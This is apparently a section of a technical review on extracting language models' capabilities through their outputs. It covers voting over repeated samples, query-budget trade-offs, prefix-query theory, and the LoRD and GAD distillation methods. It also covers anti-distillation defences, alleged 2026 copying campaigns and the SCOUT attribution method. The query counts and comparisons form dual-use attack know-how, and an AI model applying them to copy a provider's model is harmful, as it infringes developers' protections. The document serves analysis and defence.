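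A probable explanation is that accuracy after distillation underestimates what the copy has learned. A copy that solves a problem on 5% of attempts scores very low on an ordinary test. But in 64 attempts it has about a 96% chance ($1 - 0.95^{64}$) of finding the right answer at least once, and reinforcement learning can build on that success. In separate tests without a defence, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the share of problems a model could solve at least once in many attempts more than reinforcement learning did. Spoiled traces may reduce the copy's accuracy but leave much of this benefit.

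The experiment used one small copy from the same model family as its victim. According to the paper, findings about reinforcement learning on some Qwen models don't hold for other families. The experiment tested poisoned traces only from antidistillation sampling. The argument also applies to rewriting, sentence deletion and adapters, since all three leave much of the solution in the text, but it still needs to be tested on them.

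OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already defend against copying by showing users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues extend the argument to this defence by training copies on approximate traces reconstructed from summaries and final answers. After reinforcement learning, these copies improved about as much as copies trained on the full traces. The researchers conclude that a defence is likely to fail if its outputs are enough to roughly reconstruct the reasoning, and that withholding more would also hurt honest users.

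These defences probably still give some protection against attackers who can't afford reinforcement learning, which takes more computation than any other training step after a model's initial training on general text. They may also still protect tasks such as translation or essay writing, where a program can't easily check whether an answer is right. They do little to stop a well-funded company from copying mathematical or programming skill, because such a company would probably use reinforcement learning anyway.

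Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences covering whole batches of requests could work better than changes to individual answers. Hartman and colleagues describe a proposed defence of this kind, lossless anti-distillation sampling, in which similar prompts from different accounts share the same random choices. If a thousand accounts sent the toy prompt, they might all receive "one red". Each customer would still get an ordinary sample, but an attacker pooling the accounts would have one draw from the victim's distribution instead of a thousand.

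## How attackers adapt to sampled outputs

If a service samples its outputs without deliberately degrading them, an attacker can request more answers. Repeating a prompt helps the attacker find the victim model's most likely answer, but matching the model's probabilities usually takes many different prompts. An attacker who only wants to copy the model's abilities may not need to remove the randomness from sampling.

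### Repeating and voting

The simplest way to undo sampling is to send the same prompt many times and keep the most common answer. In the toy model under plain sampling, each draw has a probability of 0.36 of being "a red" and 0.20 of being "the red", the next most likely answer. After $n$ draws, "a red" leads "the red" by an average of $0.16n$ occurrences, with a standard deviation of about $0.73\sqrt{n}$.

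The chance that "the red" is ahead falls to 5% after about 56 draws, by the normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't rely on that approximation and guarantees that the chance is at most $e^{-0.0128n}$, which takes about 234 draws to reach 5%. "The blue" is close behind "the red" with a probability of 0.175, so the chance that some rival is ahead after 56 draws could be as high as 8%.

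The number of draws an attacker needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two probabilities. If the probabilities were 0.36 and 0.34, the attacker would need about 4,700 draws, according to the normal approximation.

Voting on whole outputs fails for long texts because the same text almost never comes up twice, so each output usually gets only one vote. In the earlier example, where two answers had a 95% chance of choosing the same token at each step, an attacker would expect the first matching pair of 100-token answers after about 18 draws. For 500-token answers, it would take about half a million draws.

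Voting works much better when the attacker can ignore the wording and compare short final answers. If only the colour matters in the toy example, "red" has 66% of the probability, "blue" 21.5% and "green" 12.5%, and about nine draws are enough to separate "red" from "blue" at the same 5% error. Similarly, a hundred different solutions to a mathematics problem may end in the same number. For translations, the minimum-Bayes-risk method described earlier works as a kind of soft vote, in which similar outputs raise each other's scores even if they aren't identical.

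A vote finds the victim's most common answer, which may be wrong. If the victim gives the right answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 45% of the time, collecting more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win. In Hua and colleagues' experiment on hidden skills, taking the most common of three answers didn't help. The winner also depends on the decoder. At a temperature near zero, the toy service would nearly always return "the red", and voting would not recover "a red" however many answers the attacker collected.

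Collecting training data by voting takes many queries, since 56 draws for each of 1,000 prompts come to 56,000. An attacker could instead train on single samples and run beam search on the copy, as described earlier.

### More prompts or more answers

An attacker with a fixed query budget can send many prompts once or fewer prompts several times. Suppose they want to estimate an average over all prompts, such as the direction of one training step. With $m$ prompts and $k$ answers to each, the variance of the estimate is

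$$\frac{V_b}{m} + \frac{V_w}{mk}$$

where $V_b$ is the variance between prompts and $V_w$ is the variance between answers to the same prompt. The budget fixes $mk$, and with it the second term. The first term is smallest when $m$ is as large as possible, so the attacker should ask for one answer per prompt.

This changes if good prompts are hard to find. If finding one takes as many resources as collecting $c$ answers, the best number of answers per prompt is $\sqrt{c\,V_w/V_b}$. For example, if the two variances are equal and $c = 16$, the best number is four. The formula is only a rough guide, because training a neural network involves more than estimating one average.

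Collecting only one answer per prompt also makes it hard to measure how random the victim model is. If an attacker sends 1,000 different prompts and half of the answers start with "the" and half with "a", the victim may be picking the first word at random each time, or it may have a fixed first word for each prompt. Training a copy on these answers distinguishes the two cases only if the copy learns a pattern in the prompts that predicts the first word. Sending each prompt twice distinguishes them directly, because a victim with fixed choices always repeats its first word, while a random one does so half the time. An attacker who wants accurate probabilities should therefore repeat at least some prompts.

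Hard problems with known answers are scarcer than ordinary chat prompts, and people who build open reasoning datasets reuse these problems. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that drawing up to 16 answers per question was an effective way to enlarge a dataset. Panigrahi and colleagues also used 16 answers per problem. In translation experiments by Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues, ten samples per sentence were usually better than one beam output.

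The choice of prompts also matters, but clever selection hasn't helped much so far. Hasan compared two ways of choosing prompts from a suite with ten categories, including coding, summaries, ambiguous requests and technical questions. Favouring prompts on which models disagreed didn't consistently beat random draws spread across the categories. After training, another model could still detect differences between teacher and student. These were concentrated in formatting, technical questions and slightly altered prompts, so an attacker may need a broad range of prompts to match the teacher in all of them.

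### Choosing where an answer starts

Some services let users supply the beginning of an answer and sample the rest. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that an attacker with such queries can approximate the victim's whole distribution as closely as they like if the victim model is low-rank. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the output length, vocabulary size, rank and required accuracy.

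The rank measures how many really different continuations a model has. Suppose the toy model had a fourth first word, "its", followed by "red" 65% of the time, "blue" 22.5% and "green" 12.5%, the averages of the percentages for "the" and "a". An attacker who already knows the continuations of "the" and "a" only has to find the mixing weights for "its". A model has low rank if, at every position, the continuations of all possible beginnings are combinations of a few.

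The algorithm searches for a small set of beginnings whose continuations can be combined, with weights no larger than about 1, to build the continuations of all other beginnings. Large weights would magnify the sampling error. Errors could also build up from one token to the next, so at every step the algorithm replaces its estimate with the closest valid distribution, as measured by a form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

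The problem is much harder if attackers can't choose how the text begins. Low-rank models include hidden Markov models, an older kind of sequence model, and researchers believe no efficient method can learn all hidden Markov models from ordinary samples alone. So the result depends as much on what the service lets users send as on the randomness of its answers.

Nobody has shown that large language models satisfy Liu and Moitra's assumption. The attack by Carlini and colleagues relied on a model's raw next-token scores being linear combinations of a few thousand columns. Liu and Moitra need a similar property for the probabilities of whole continuations, but this doesn't follow because converting scores into probabilities is nonlinear. Their algorithm also needs queries that a chat service doesn't offer if it always starts its own answer from the beginning.

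### Keeping the correct answers

An attacker who wants to copy the victim model's skill at a task can sample several answers to each problem and discard the wrong ones. To identify the wrong ones, the attacker needs known answers or a program that checks each sample, such as a set of tests for code. If the victim solves a problem on 20% of attempts, the attacker needs five queries on average to get each correct solution.

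The evidence that filtering helps is weak. Guha and colleagues tried a range of filters on their reasoning data, and none gave a significant improvement. Panigrahi and colleagues found the same when they removed wrong answers. One reason may be that removing wrong answers also removes many hard problems. If half of the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the victim gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right, hard problems make up only 18% of the filtered data. Filtering by final answer can also discard useful steps from wrong solutions and keep bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

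Filtering also changes the distribution of the sampled outputs, which matters to an attacker who wants to match the victim's probabilities. A copy trained only on correct answers will be right more often than its victim, so it will match the victim less closely.

### Learning from the copy's own answers: LoRD

Ordinary training shows the copy one sampled answer and pushes up the probability of exactly that text. Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD), the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the victim's answer to choose between answers that the copy has written itself. It works in rounds:

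1. The attacker sends each prompt to the victim once and stores the answer.
2. The copy writes two answers of its own to each prompt.
3. After a training update, the attacker checks how much the update changed the copy's probability for each of the two.
4. The answer whose probability rose more becomes the good example and the other becomes the bad one. If even the good one looks unpromising, the victim's stored answer replaces it.
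5. The next update raises the good example and the victim's answer relative to the bad one.

Suppose the victim's stored answer is "a blue" and the copy generates "a red" and "the green". Training towards "a blue" makes the copy more likely to start with "a", so "a red" probably becomes more likely too. LoRD then treats "a red" as good, although the victim never returned it for this prompt.

The main victim was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the copy was Llama 3 8B. The translation tests, all into English, used only 16 queries, and the PIQA test of everyday physical reasoning used 64. Translation scores are BLEU, and PIQA scores are the percentage of correct answers.

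| Task | Victim | Copy before training | Ordinary training | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| PIQA | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |

LoRD beat ordinary training in each row, but only the Finnish and PIQA gains were clearly larger than the variation between runs. The difference on summaries was not significant. On PIQA, LoRD reached its best score with about 87% fewer queries.

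Sixteen examples are too few to teach a model German, so Llama 3 could presumably translate already. The examples mostly taught it to answer in the expected form, such as by printing only the translation. The results therefore show how few examples an attacker needs to bring out a skill the copy already has, but they are weaker evidence about teaching it a new one. LoRD also needs a reasonably capable copy. When the copy had fewer than a billion parameters, LoRD sometimes did worse than ordinary training.

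The theory behind the method is less convincing than the results. Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary training needs enough queries to cover every possible response, a number that grows exponentially with response length. This is true of a lookup table, but in their own experiments ordinary training achieved most of the gain with 16 answers. They also argue that a copy with zero loss has learned the victim's distribution. In their proof, such a copy assigns probability 1 to the victim's one stored answer, which is correct for a deterministic victim but not for one that samples.

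LoRD matched the victim's token probabilities no better than ordinary training did. Liang and colleagues could measure this directly because the victim, GPT-3.5-turbo, returned its top five token probabilities. On new prompts, the divergence from the victim was 0.033 for LoRD and 0.032 for ordinary training. They describe the copy from ordinary training as having the sharper distribution, but it was flatter according to their entropy figures.

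They also tried asking the victim which of the copy's two answers was better. With 16 queries, this gave a BLEU score of at most 22.8 for German, compared with 27.1 for LoRD in the same test. With 256 queries, training broke down and the score fell to 5 or below. If both of the copy's answers are bad, the victim can only choose the less bad one, so the copy never sees a good translation. The victim's judgments were also unreliable, since it chose the first answer only a third of the time even though the order was random.

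Liang and colleagues treat the victim's temperature and sampling method as unknown to the attacker, and they don't compare different settings. They designed LoRD for victims whose answers vary, but they don't test whether it helps more when the answers vary more.

### Learning from a discriminator

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-5-Chat using generative adversarial distillation (GAD), in which a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the victim's answers from the copy's.

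They first collected one GPT-5-Chat answer to each of about 200,000 prompts from public chat logs. They then trained the copy on these answers once in the ordinary way. At the same time, they trained the discriminator, which started from the same weights, to score the victim's answer to each prompt higher than the copy's.

In the main stage, the copy generates eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. Reinforcement learning makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. The discriminator also keeps training so that it can still recognise the copy's answers as they improve. This stage takes two more passes through the prompts and needs no further queries to the victim.

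Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, work out what a perfect discriminator would learn. Its score for an answer $y$ is

$$\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} + c$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the victim's and the copy's probabilities and $c$ is the same for every answer to that prompt. If the copy writes "a red" 20% of the time and the victim 36%, the score is 0.59 above $c$, and training makes "a red" more common. When the two distributions are equal, all scores are equal and the pressure stops. So one sampled answer per prompt can in principle be enough to find the victim's distribution, provided that the discriminator learns from similar prompts.

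The average of this score over the copy's own answers is $-D(Q\,\|\,P)$, apart from the constant. Ordinary training reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, $D(P\,\|\,Q)$. The difference matters for a copy too small to learn everything. A copy that always prints "a red" has an infinite $D(P\,\|\,Q)$, as shown earlier, but its $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is only log(1/0.36), or about 1.02. Training with a discriminator therefore puts a finite penalty on a copy that produces only some of the victim's answers. In a small simulation by Ye and colleagues, the ordinary copy spread its probability over all the outputs, while the copy trained with a discriminator concentrated on a region it could represent well.

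The table shows results on 500 held-out chat prompts. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt and then rated both answers. A score of 50 means the model did as well as the reference. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

| Copy | Before training | Ordinary training | GAD | Length, ordinary | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
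| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD wins every comparison, and human judges also preferred its answers. But the largest copy scores higher than GPT-5-Chat, so the score probably doesn't measure skill very precisely. GAD's answers were 13% to 33% longer than the victim's, and automatic judges often favour longer answers. Ye and colleagues also picked the version of each copy with the highest GPT-4o score, which probably inflates the results somewhat.

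The ordinary copies resembled the victim more closely in other ways. Their answers were nearly the same length as the victim's, and the one copy Ye and colleagues checked shared more short word sequences with the victim than its GAD counterpart did. GAD therefore seems to produce copies that are rated higher but agree somewhat less with the victim, which suits an attacker who wants a skilled model but not one who wants a faithful stand-in.

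Training the 14-billion-parameter copy with this method took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs. The method fails if the discriminator stops learning. In one test with a frozen discriminator, the copy learned within about 300 steps to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well but no longer resembled the victim's.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same GPT-5-Chat answers, two copies and three different judges. Averaged over four sets of prompts, GAD beat ordinary training by 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the copy and the judge. They gained another 1.0 to 2.0 points by training the discriminator partly on the copy's older answers, so that it could still detect mistakes the copy might make again. The gains are consistent but small. *SODA* (2026), which also covers distillation from text alone, still describes ordinary training on the victim's answers as the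 dominant approach.

Ye and colleagues report a temperature of 0.8 for training and sampling but give no separate setting for GPT-5-Chat. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues reused the same GPT-5-Chat answers, so neither study shows how the results would change if the victim's outputs were more or less random.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

Of the 16 million exchanges in its February 2026 accusation, Anthropic attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The DeepSeek figure is smaller than the set of GPT-5-Chat answers that Ye and colleagues collected for research. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek used some requests to have Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A similar approach failed for Liang and colleagues, though a stronger judge with detailed grading rules may well do better.

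Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* that OpenAI, like Anthropic, has reported attempts to collect its models' answers for training competing models.

These are allegations by a competitor of the accused companies. Anthropic didn't publish the exchanges, so outsiders can't check the counts or who was responsible.

If the figures are right, variation in Claude's answers didn't stop people from collecting them on a large scale. This is only weak evidence about how much sampling hinders extraction, because the announcement doesn't give the sampling temperature, how many requests repeated a prompt, or how much any model improved as a result. Nobody knows whether 16 million deterministic answers would have improved the copies more. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of the amount of training data, since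 one exchange can be a short reply or a long coding session.

### What a provider can see

Some of these adaptations leave traces in the provider's records. An attacker who votes has to send the same prompt dozens of times, and a provider can count repeats. Liang and colleagues suggest looking at the number of queries and the distribution of their contents. But they point out that the provider has to store every user's queries and may accuse honest customers. Researchers who test a model's reliability, for example, also repeat prompts.

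A copy's style can also reveal which model it was copied from. Jang and colleagues' method, SCOUT, needs only text from the suspected copy and from a list of candidate victims. It replaces each word with its grammatical type, such as noun or verb, counts sequences of three to five types, and measures how far the copy's pattern is from each candidate's. These patterns differ between models. For example, Llama 3.3 often uses headings such as "Step 1", and Qwen 3 often writes "let me" followed by a verb.

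Raw distances can mislead because some candidates have a style close to that of most other models. Suppose the copy is at a distance of 0.30 from candidate A and 0.35 from candidate B. If other models are on average 0.25 from A and 0.45 from B, each with a spread of 0.05, the copy is one spread farther from A than average and two spreads closer to B. SCOUT would choose B, or no candidate if B's lead over the alternatives were too small.

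Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models whose developers had started from distilled copies of DeepSeek-R1 and trained them further. SCOUT identified R1 as the source of all twelve, on each of four sets of prompts. In a separate test on copies trained for the purpose, it identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversations. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, SCOUT did not identify any of the others as the source.

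The method can only identify a model on the list, and it often fails to distinguish the source from closely related models on that list. Later training on other data can also hide an earlier source. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used the victim's answers, and that a positive result needs other evidence to support it.

Their tests of decoder settings also help judge how far sampling protects a victim. In the original experiment, each teacher used its own default settings, so the copies might have picked up the settings and not the model. The researchers generated the training text again with temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for all three teachers, and trained 19 new copies. Every copy moved closer to its true teacher than to any other candidate. The average shift was 0.163, compared with 0.167 under the original settings.

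They also trained three different copies on text from GPT-OSS-120B at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and measured how much closer each copy's style was to the teacher's than to the other candidates'. Changing the temperature moved this margin by about 0.014 on average, while the average margins for different teachers differed by up to 0.193. The margin was slightly larger at 1.0 than at 0.3 for all three copies.

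The extra randomness didn't prevent the copies from learning the teacher's habits, probably because a habit shows up across thousands of answers even when each answer is random. Three copies are too few to establish that a higher temperature helps, and the test didn't include a deterministic teacher, since the lowest temperature was 0.3.
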